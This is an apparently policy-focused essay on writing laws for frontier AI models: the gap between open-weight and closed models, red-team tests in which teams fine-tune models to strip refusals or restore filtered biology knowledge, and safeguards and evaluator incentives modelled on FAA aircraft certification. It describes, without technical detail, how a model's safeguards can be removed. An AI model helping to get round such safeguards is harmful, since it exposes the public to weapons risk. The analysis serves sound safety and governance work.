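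This test was much more informative than asking the released model dangerous questions, which it would have refused to answer. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might do better by training the model on the biology documents the company had removed. They also found that removing about half of certain biology data had made no noticeable difference to the model's scores, even though that filter would have satisfied a rule that only required developers to filter their data.

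Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported such tests before release. Requiring OpenAI's procedure would therefore codify a single firm's practice. A legislature could instead require that an independent team with a stated budget be unable to make the model dangerous by modifying and attacking it. For hosted models, the team would attack through the service, using any fine-tuning the company offers its customers. The same rule would then apply to both kinds of developer, with each model tested against the attacks that its form of release makes possible.

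### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models now trail closed models closely enough to affect how much safety rules for closed models can achieve. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general capability. That gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

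In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open-weight models six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a gap of four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on whether the benchmarks are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of eight to ten months on private ones and four to six on public ones. This may be because developers train on public questions or similar material, which could make open models look closer to the frontier on public tests than they are.

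A limit on a closed model can therefore give the public a few months to prepare before a model with similar abilities is available without the limit. The Institute warns that a narrower gap leaves cyber defenders less time, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI reports, for example, that in October the open-weight model GLM 5.3 created working attacks on six releases of Firefox, using fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000. A software company can respond by delivering its fixes faster, but there may be no equally quick response when a model helps someone with a biological weapon.

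The available models may also have few safeguards to begin with. GLM-5.2, an earlier model from the same Chinese company, refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that because of open-weight models, the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos, a powerful closed model, no longer matters. This argument is stronger for abilities that open-weight models already have than for those they are expected to gain in six months, where a delay still has some value.

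### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act partly exempts free and open-source models. Their providers don't have to prepare technical documentation for officials or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, whose providers have to assess and reduce that risk whether or not they publish the weights.

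The EU's code of practice applies the same rules to open-weight models by adjusting the safeguards to the form of release. Samwald and colleagues ask for measures that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking account of how the provider distributes the model. They list delaying publication of the weights as a possible measure. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends when the provider publishes them.

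California's SB 53 has no special exemption for open-weight models. Developers must describe how they secure "unreleased" weights, but not published ones, which would be impossible to secure. The law otherwise treats publishing a model much like offering it as a service. A large developer of open-weight models can comply fairly easily. But the law doesn't require it to test what people could turn the model into, so the developer's framework could cover only the version it releases.

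The FRONTIER Act, still before the U.S. House of Representatives, addresses the release of weights more directly. Like California's law, it requires cybersecurity only for weights that aren't public, but it also lists "releasing a model weight" as a possible "substantial modification". A company that had offered a model as a service for a year and then published its weights might therefore need to publish a new report, including the results of any catastrophic risk assessments made under its framework. This duty would apply only if the change were significant and made a new assessment necessary, under criteria written by the Under Secretary. The simplest criterion would be to always treat publishing a frontier model's weights as a substantial modification.

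The timing is a greater weakness, because the developer may publish this report on the same day as the weights. If a reader then finds a serious mistake, the developer can't withdraw the model as it could a hosted one. Congress could require the report a few weeks before release for open-weight models. Outside researchers could test the model in the meantime, since the bill doesn't count sharing it mainly for evaluation as deployment.

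The bill's emergency orders have a similar limit. An order against a model also covers modified versions of it and, by default, later models trained largely on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. The Secretary of Commerce can also restrict particular channels of access, which could mean stopping a company from publishing a model's weights while still letting it offer the model as a service. This power is much more useful before the weights are released than after.

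### Allowances, equal limits or stricter proof

Some people think open-weight developers need special allowances. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) warns that seemingly neutral rules, such as liability for what other people do with a model, can burden open developers far more than closed ones. Open weights also have benefits that a risk assessment can easily leave out. Casper and colleagues mention independent research and the decentralisation of power, and note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Hospitals and companies can also run open-weight models without sending their data to anyone.

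Others apply the same risk limit to every developer. The EU took this position for models with systemic risk, and OpenAI did much the same voluntarily when it judged the modified gpt-oss by the threshold it uses for its closed models. Under this approach, an open-weight developer can use different safeguards but may not leave the public in greater danger.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, partly because nobody can reverse the decision. They thought a developer should therefore have especially good evidence before publishing the weights.

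An equal limit on risk already requires some of this extra evidence, if the limit covers the whole time people can use the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that tests miss a dangerous ability in one model in ten, and that such a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each month of use. If a company discovers the ability after two months and withdraws its hosted model, the average risk to the public is about 0.1 × 0.2% = 0.02%. If the weights are public and people use them for five years, the chance of catastrophe from a dangerous model is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or 5.8%, and the average risk is 0.58%. Reducing that to 0.02% would require tests that miss a dangerous ability in only about one model in 290.

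The difference would be smaller if people soon replaced the open model with a newer one, or if society learned to defend itself. It would also be smaller if the company took two years to discover the problem, or if someone stole the hosted model's weights. But the reason for demanding better evidence is the length of the exposure, which an assessor can take into account without a separate rule against open weights.

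The case for allowances is strong when a duty is impossible or pointless, such as monitoring users whom the developer can't see. It is much weaker when the allowance would let a developer leave the public exposed to more risk. If the benefits of openness justify accepting more risk, legislators should argue for that directly and state how much more they would accept. An exemption from testing doesn't set such a limit, and without testing nobody knows how much risk the public is taking.

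### When an equal limit would stop a release

Suppose a law says a model passes a safety test only if a skilled team with $100,000 to spend on computing fails to get usable help with a biological weapon. Two companies have trained equally capable models, both with the dangerous knowledge. One company offers its model through a service with good classifiers, and the team fails to get past them. The other wants to publish its model's weights, but the team removes the model's refusals in an afternoon, and the model fails the test.

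The law doesn't mention open weights, but it has stopped their release. The developer could filter its training data and start again, but on present evidence $100,000 would be far more than enough to undo the filtering that researchers have tested in small models. The modified gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's threshold because it wasn't capable enough, so the result isn't evidence that its safeguards were durable. As models improve, fewer will pass for that reason. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace. Unless safeguards become much more durable, an equal limit could eventually prevent anyone from publishing the weights of a frontier model.

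The second developer fails because its model would leave more risk, and a hosted company with poor classifiers would fail too, so the limit would not be a disguised copy of the hosted company's practices. The second developer could still offer its full model as a service and publish a weaker one. But competition and independent research would decline, and established companies with large hosted services would benefit. Legislators should consider those losses when they decide how strict the limit is. They should not set a limit that no capable open-weight model can meet and then claim that it does not affect openness.

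Developers have a good argument for releasing a model if an equally dangerous one is already available. Stopping the second release would do little for the public, because an attacker could download the first. OpenAI applied this argument about marginal risk, the extra risk that a release adds to what already exists, to gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, and reports that on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level.

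But small additions accumulate. On the tests with SecureBio, the modified gpt-oss scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 model with web browsing. If a regulator allowed every release to be four points better than the last, ten releases would add 40 points without any single one looking like a large step. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. The FDA's experience with medical devices, each approved for its similarity to an earlier one, shows how a chain of comparisons can drift from its starting point.

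Comparing a new model with those already available also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. If a company outside the law's reach publishes a dangerous model, every other company can cite it to justify releasing one that is just as dangerous. Refusing all these releases would penalise careful developers without removing the original model. It is therefore reasonable in some cases to allow models that are equally dangerous, but it is not reasonable to allow more dangerous ones.

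The comparison also has to be fair. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models as they had fine-tuned gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become and overestimated what gpt-oss added. Test scores may also not reflect differences that matter to an attacker, such as how often a model makes things up or how easy it is to modify and run. If two models perform equally well but one runs on a laptop and the other needs a rack of expensive chips, the first could give many more people the same ability.

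The FRONTIER Act leaves the choice of baseline unclear. It counts help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if the help is "not publicly available". A developer could argue that its model adds no catastrophic risk by giving help that an existing open-weight model already makes publicly available. But the bill separately excludes information that people can find from "a source other than a foundation model", which suggests that its drafters did not want developers to use one AI model to excuse another. Congress could settle the matter by adding the same words to the weapons provision.

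A fixed limit with a narrow exception would handle the hard case better than marginal risk alone. A developer whose model exceeded the limit could still publish it if independent testers put the same effort into modifying an already available model and found that model at least as dangerous in every area the law covers. The available model could not come from the same developer or an affiliate, because a company could otherwise qualify for the exception by first publishing a model through a foreign subsidiary. The testers would need enough trials to rule out a meaningful increase in danger, as makers of generic drugs do, and would compare each new release with the same reference model so that small errors didn't add up. The exception would also need an expiry date, because a new vaccine or software repair could make the reference model harmless, and its existence would then no longer justify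 releasing something more dangerous.

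## Which drafting choices keep the rules open without weakening them?

Suppose the leading developer stores its users' conversations and scans them for signs of weapons work, and a legislature copies the practice into law:

> A developer shall store every conversation with its models for 30 days, scan all of them daily with a second model, and suspend any user who seeks help with a biological weapon.

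A developer that has promised hospitals not to store their data can't comply with this hypothetical clause, and neither can one that publishes its model's weights. The leader complies even if its scanner misses most attacks. Several drafting techniques can open such a clause to other methods, but each also gives a careless developer a new way to do less.

### State the purpose before the method

> The purpose of this section is to keep people from getting usable help with a biological weapon from a released model.

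The law's stated purpose has to describe the harm it is meant to prevent, because a purpose such as "to detect misuse in conversations" would make the leading firm's method part of the goal. If the purpose describes the harm, a developer that removed dangerous biology from its training data can argue that it has achieved that purpose.

A rule that states only its purpose may be too vague to enforce. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, faced this complaint when it rewrote Part 23, its design rules for aircraft with up to 19 passenger seats. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) replaced detailed requirements with general statements of what an aircraft must achieve, and took effect in August 2017. NATCA, a union that represents FAA engineers, thought the new rules were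 too "stripped down" for inexperienced people to apply. The FAA answered that the new rules maintained or raised the level of safety, and it published a table matching the old rules to the new ones. An engineer who is unsure how much risk a general rule allows can look up the detailed rule it replaced.

Frontier AI has no older rules to consult, so a purpose clause needs an accompanying measurable limit, such as how many hours a model's safeguards must withstand skilled attackers.

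### Accept several means of compliance

> A developer may meet this limit by any means that the agency has accepted. Scanning conversations is one accepted means.

Part 23 works similarly. Under FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 23.2010*, an applicant must use "a means of compliance, which may include consensus standards, accepted by the Administrator". The main consensus standards come from ASTM, a private standards body. The agency reviewed 35 of them as a basis for complying with 65 sections of Part 23 in *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2020). FAA's *AC 23.2010-1* (2017) defines a means of compliance as "one method, but not the only method". An applicant can also propose its own method, or use the old detailed rules free of charge, except on control, stalls and icing, where the new rules require more.

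The rewrite was meant to help companies with unusual designs. Under the old rules, they often needed an exemption, special conditions or a formal finding that their design was equally safe, all of which took time. An advisory committee reported that many in the industry saw avoiding novel designs as the only way to reduce the business risk. Now the FAA examines a new method closely the first time someone proposes it, and can accept it afterwards without repeating the formal process.

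Much of the old detail survives in other documents. The FAA's *Part 23 Amdt 23-64 Implementation Procedures Guide* describes a "detailed design standard" for each aircraft, "of the same level of detail as prescriptive regulations". Abbott Aerospace, a design firm, argued that ASTM's standards would become law in practice because no other route to certification was realistic, and that companies would buy them believing they were compulsory. The FAA replied that the standards were cheap and optional. But it also expected manufacturers to be reluctant to develop their own methods once internationally accepted ones existed, unless they had a new process or technology.

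Firms with new technology still have a harder time. The methods in the FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026) are for traditional aircraft, "not for novel designs". The FAA's standards staff determine the criteria for electric propulsion. In 2016 the agency planned to bring most unusual aircraft under Part 23, but in 2022 it decided to certify electric air taxis that take off vertically as a special class, with criteria set for each design.

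A committee of manufacturers may also write a weak standard. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, told the FAA about a case where it thought consensus standards had not protected adequately against flutter, a vibration that can tear an aircraft apart. The FAA guards against weak standards mainly by editing what the committee sends. It accepts some sections unchanged and adds its own provisions to others (FAA, 2025). In the 2026 list, the FAA accepts ASTM's standard on fuel storage unchanged but rewrites parts of the one on low-speed flight, including how far an aircraft may roll during a stall. An AI agency that accepted an industry body's standard would need engineers who could edit it in the same way.

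The Part 23 rewrite is good evidence that a regulator can run such a system, but its results are hard to judge. The FAA forecast costs of $3.9 million and benefits of $27.8 million, of which $9.9 million would come from cheaper certification and the rest from greater safety. There is little published evidence on whether certification has since become faster or cheaper. Accident figures would not settle whether the rewrite improved safety, because most small aircraft now flying were certified under older rules. Even a fall in accidents among new aircraft would not show that accepting more methods had made flying safer, because the rewrite also made the stall requirements stricter.

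### Who decides that another method is equally safe?

> A developer may use a method that the agency has not accepted if the developer shows that the method meets the limit in this section. The agency shall decide within 90 days and publish its reasons.

This equivalence clause requires the developer to prove that its own method meets the limit, since it knows that method best and would gain from approval. Because the method is judged against the limit and not against the leader's system, the developer doesn't need access to that system and can't pass merely by matching a poor one.

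American aviation law has long had a similar provision. The FAA can certify an aircraft that breaks a design rule if other features give it an "equivalent level of safety". Cirrus, then a newcomer, used this route for its SR20, certified in 1998. The company relied on a wing that resisted spins and a parachute that could lower the whole aircraft to the ground, instead of demonstrating spin recovery in the prescribed way. Under the FAA's 2026 list, however, "descent arrest systems" such as parachutes do not show compliance with the current rule on stalls and spins.

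An equivalence clause works only if the rule's purpose and limit settle which harm counts. A parachute helps people survive after the pilot has lost control, while a better wing makes losing control less likely. Whether they are equivalent depends on whether the rule is meant to prevent the loss of control or the deaths. The same question applies to scanning conversations, because a scanner that catches a user the next day may have done nothing to stop the model from helping that user.

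The agency also has to decide who makes the judgement. The FAA authorises private engineers, many of them employed by manufacturers, to confirm that a design complies with the rules. They can do this if the FAA has already accepted the method and they have shown they can apply it. If the method is new, the FAA may ask them only for a recommendation and make the decision itself. AI law could divide the work similarly, with licensed evaluators applying accepted methods and government staff ruling on new ones. Competitors could submit evidence but should not vote on the outcome.

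This arrangement needs a capable agency. The NTSB warned that FAA engineers reviewing new technology could again have too little guidance and training, as they did with the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. NATCA asked how an engineer would recognise a good showing of compliance, and how to answer an applicant who complained of unfair treatment. Published decisions help with both questions. A deadline keeps a small firm from running out of money while it waits, but a missed deadline should never count as approval, or an understaffed agency would approve dangerous methods by falling behind. The law could instead require the agency to explain the delay and refund the application fee.

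### The EU's shortcut for similar models

The EU's code of practice has its own test of equivalence that compares models instead of methods. A signatory can skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. The new model must score no higher, or only negligibly higher, than the reference model on quick tests of the relevant abilities. The signatory must also be unaware of any difference in capabilities, design or safeguards that would raise the risk.

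The reference-model provision saves a developer from paying for the same evaluation every time it makes a small update. But the developer has to know the reference model well, which usually requires having built it or being able to download its weights. An incumbent that has assessed five earlier models has five possible references, while an entrant with a closed model and no predecessor has to pay for the full evaluation. That is reasonable, since nobody has assessed the entrant's model before, but it means the provision mostly saves incumbents money.

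The provision can also weaken safety if small differences add up from one model to the next, as they can when the FDA clears a device because it resembles an earlier one. The code partly guards against this by requiring the developer to find another reference model or carry out the full assessment if a reference model turns out not to be safe. A stronger version would require developers to compare every update with the last fully evaluated model and to carry out a new evaluation after a fixed period.

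### Let guidance expire

> Guidance that names a method expires after two years unless the agency renews it. To renew it, the agency shall publish evidence that the method still works and compare the method with newer ones.

Guidance that never expires can preserve the leader's method long after a better one appears. An expiry date makes the agency look again.

The agency might respond by renewing everything without a proper review, so the clause requires evidence. Or it might let useful guidance lapse, leaving developers with no accepted method. The legal limit should therefore remain in force when the guidance expires, and a developer already using the method should have a few months to justify it or switch to another, unless the agency has found that the method no longer protects people.

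The FAA sets no general expiry date for the means of compliance it accepts, but it accepts particular dated editions of ASTM's standards and reviews new editions as they appear. It also keeps the old Part 23 available indefinitely as a means of compliance. This makes sense for wings and engines, because an old method of proving that a wing is strong enough still works, whereas AI safeguards stop working when attackers find a way around them. The FRONTIER Act, still before the U.S. House of Representatives, would address this problem for evaluators by requiring that an independent verification organisation (IVO) lose its licence if changes in technology make its methods obsolete.

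### Publish the tests

> The agency shall publish each test in enough detail for a competent laboratory to repeat it without any developer's proprietary software, data or model. The agency may keep individual test questions secret.

An entrant can then run the test before applying and fix any problems it finds. If the test instead relies on the leader's classifier to score the answers, the leader can charge for access and knows in advance how its own model will do. The classifier may also give answers lower scores merely because they differ from those of the leader's model.

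Publishing a test makes it easier to train a model to pass it, and may give attackers ideas. Keeping the questions secret and changing them often makes training for the test harder. To avoid helping attackers, the agency could withhold some attack techniques and let entrants rehearse with them in a secure laboratory.

Someone also has to check that the tests measure what they are meant to measure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft and forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, would have given this job to a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would have catalogued the metrics used in industry and academia and tested how well they worked. An agency could use that evidence to reject a leading firm's benchmark before every other developer had to use it.

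AI law should avoid a gap in aviation regulation. The FAA publishes the consensus standards it has accepted but protects the proprietary interests of companies that develop their own methods, so a newcomer may be unable to learn how an earlier applicant satisfied the FAA. An AI agency could keep a safeguard's design secret and still publish what kind of evidence the developer supplied, how strong it was and what it proved.

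### Explain why an industry practice became the rule

> If the agency adopts a method that a covered developer already uses, it shall state who proposed the method, which developers use it, what evidence shows that it works, and which alternatives the agency considered.

The agency may have good reasons to adopt the leading firm's method. If it has to write them down, an entrant can see what evidence would support a different method, and a court can check whether the agency considered any alternatives. The FRONTIER Act would require part of this, because the Under Secretary for AI Security would have to make regulations under the ordinary federal procedure, which involves public comment and a statement of reasons. But that procedure generally doesn't cover guidance, where a leading firm's method is most likely to appear.

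The reasons given for a rule should include who gave the advice behind it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), an expert group's report on implementing California's SB 53, discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The report supports letting companies design their own safety practices while the government verifies them. The job changes may not have made the advice any worse, but readers who know about them can look more closely at the parts those companies would like.

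Writing reasons takes time, and a company that dislikes a new safeguard could sue because the explanation was too short. In an emergency, the agency could adopt a method for six months and publish its full reasons before making it permanent.

### Who checks the evaluators?

A law that accepts many methods depends on people who can judge them. An applicant for an IVO licence under the FRONTIER Act must propose its own metrics and methods, explain how it will keep them up to date, list its staff's qualifications and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary can consult expert panels before deciding. Anthropic's leaked draft has no such licence and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators. Hashim quotes Nat Purser of the research group AVERI, who objected that a law displacing state rules should at least create "a federal regulatory regime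 that can evolve in time".

Licensing verifiers leaves room for different testing methods. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard and letting competing verifiers improve their methods for testing against it. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". But under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the developer chooses its evaluator, so verifiers may compete to be lenient, as critics of Anthropic's draft predicted. Leniency could have serious consequences because, as Mowshowitz points out, the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company under Anthropic's draft.

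The threat of losing its licence is more likely to keep an IVO honest if it has many clients. Suppose an IVO has *n* equally profitable clients. If it fails one of them, that client leaves. If it wrongly passes the client, there is a probability *q* that officials notice and revoke its licence, and it then loses all *n* clients. Leniency is more profitable if *q* × *n* is less than 1. With ten clients, officials need to catch more than 10% of wrongful passes to make leniency unprofitable. With two clients, they need to catch more than half. With one client, the threat gives the IVO no extra reason to be honest, because it would lose that client whether it failed the client or lost its licence. Few companies would count as very large developers under the bill, so most IVOs would have few clients. An IVO that cares about its reputation or hopes to win more clients has stronger reasons to be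 honest than this calculation suggests.

The bill requires an IVO to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't suppress it. The Under Secretary can also order a further assessment to check an IVO's findings, which raises the chance of catching a wrongful pass. An ordinary auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But the section on IVOs has no such rules, although the Under Secretary could include them in the regulations on conflicts of interest.

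Lawsuits would do little to discourage leniency. The bill makes an IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, unless willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. IVOs might be unable to get insurance without some immunity, but with this much, a negligent IVO risks only its licence and reputation.

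The Under Secretary could do more by assigning IVOs to developers and paying them from a common fund. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show which change mattered most. Assignment would also help a newcomer that couldn't otherwise find an IVO, though a developer with an unusual model should be able to ask for one with relevant expertise.

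An honest verdict must also have consequences. The FRONTIER Act's section on IVOs penalises a developer that fails to hire one, obstructs it or doesn't answer its report. It lists no penalty for a developer that answers every report but still leaves the risk too high. The government's emergency power applies only when a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom has asked Congress to let officials make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

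### When every evaluator uses the same tests

IVOs could also become too similar. Once one organisation gets a licence, others can see what the Under Secretary will accept, and the easiest way to apply is to copy its plan. Many people who can test frontier models learned how at the leading developers. The bill also lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, so three IVOs might hire the same biology laboratory. If that laboratory uses a test designed for a leading developer's model, all three will favour safeguards like that developer's, even though no law mentions them.

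Shared tests also have shared blind spots. Suppose a test misses one dangerous model in ten. Running it again may miss the same models, in which case 10% still pass. Two tests that each miss 10%, but whose mistakes are independent, would together miss only 1%. Real pairs of tests will fall somewhere in between, because the hardest models to judge are hard for every test.

Some overlap in tests is useful because nobody can compare two developers that took completely different tests. The Under Secretary could require every IVO to run a small common set of public tests and at least one strong test of its own. Each IVO would have to explain which claim about risk each test supports, and accept other evidence for the same claim. The Government Accountability Office's yearly report on the IVO market could also record how many IVOs rely on the same tests and subcontractors.

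### The clause rewritten

The clause on scanning conversations could now read as follows. The numbers are invented, and a real agency would have to justify its own.

> (1) This section is meant to keep people from getting usable help with a biological weapon from a released model. (2) Before release, five independent teams assigned by the agency shall each spend 40 hours trying to get such help in any way the release makes possible, or 120 hours if the developer could not repair or withdraw copies of the model after release. The developer may release the model only if all five teams fail. (3) A developer may use any safeguard. Guidance that names a safeguard expires after two years unless the agency renews it with published evidence. (4) After release, a developer shall keep looking for ways around its safeguards, and shall close any it learns of within three days or stop offering the model.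 (5) Instead of passing the test in (2), a developer may submit other evidence that its model poses no more risk than a model that passes. The agency shall decide within 90 days and publish its reasons. (6) The agency shall publish its test methods, which may not depend on any developer's proprietary tools, and shall give reasons whenever it adopts a method that a developer already uses.

Three hypothetical developers apply. Alder is a large company that hosts its model and scans conversations every night. Cedar is a small entrant that also hosts its model. It removed dangerous biology material from its training data, and it stores no conversations because its hospital customers forbid it. Elm removed similar material and wants to publish its model's weights.

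| Developer | Original clause | What the five teams achieve | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Complies | Three get usable help, the fastest in nine hours | Fails until it improves its safeguards |
| Cedar | Can't comply | None gets usable help in 40 hours | Passes |
| Elm | Can't comply | Two restore the missing knowledge by further training | Fails |

Alder fails even though the original clause described Alder's own system. Its nightly scan comes too late to stop a team that succeeds in nine hours. The teams attack through ordinary accounts, so scanning would count in Alder's favour if it got those accounts suspended in time. Alder could keep scanning, add a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it, and retake the test.

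Cedar passes without changing its product, but paragraph 4 still applies. Because Cedar stores no conversations, it has to find new attacks in other ways, such as hiring testers every month and paying outsiders who report weaknesses. The test itself is affordable and would cost $120,000 for five teams of three people, each working 40 hours at $200 an hour.

Elm's teams get 120 hours, so their work would cost $360,000, not counting computing. Elm can't publish this model, but it could offer the model as a service if the model passed the 40-hour test. Elm could also publish a smaller model if all five teams failed to make it dangerous. The original clause would have excluded the smaller model too, however harmless it was.

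Five failed attacks are only moderate evidence that a model resists attack. If a typical team had a 50% chance of breaking a model, all five would fail only 3% of the time, so the test would usually catch such a model. If the chance were 20%, all five would fail 33% of the time. Requiring 14 failures would reduce that to about 4%, but would nearly triple the cost. A developer that used paragraph 5 would have to provide evidence at least as strong as five failed attacks, so it couldn't avoid the test by running a smaller study.

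Residual risk falls at first. The original clause allowed Alder to leave its model as it was, even though three out of five skilled teams could get dangerous help from it. Suppose that under the new clause a skilled team has a 20% chance of getting dangerous help from any one model that passes. An attacker who tries both Alder's improved model and Cedar's then has a 36% chance of success if the attempts are independent, still well below the original 60%.

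But if five such models were on the market, an attacker who tried all of them would have a 67% chance of breaking at least one, which is higher than before. That figure somewhat overstates the danger, because someone who can't break one model is less likely to break the next, and each attempt takes another 40 hours. New companies would also have added risk under the original clause, by entering the market with scanners as poor as Alder's. Still, a limit on each model doesn't cap the total risk from all of them. The agency would need the power to make the test harder as the number of capable models grows, and would have to apply the harder test to Alder's existing model as well as to the next entrant's.
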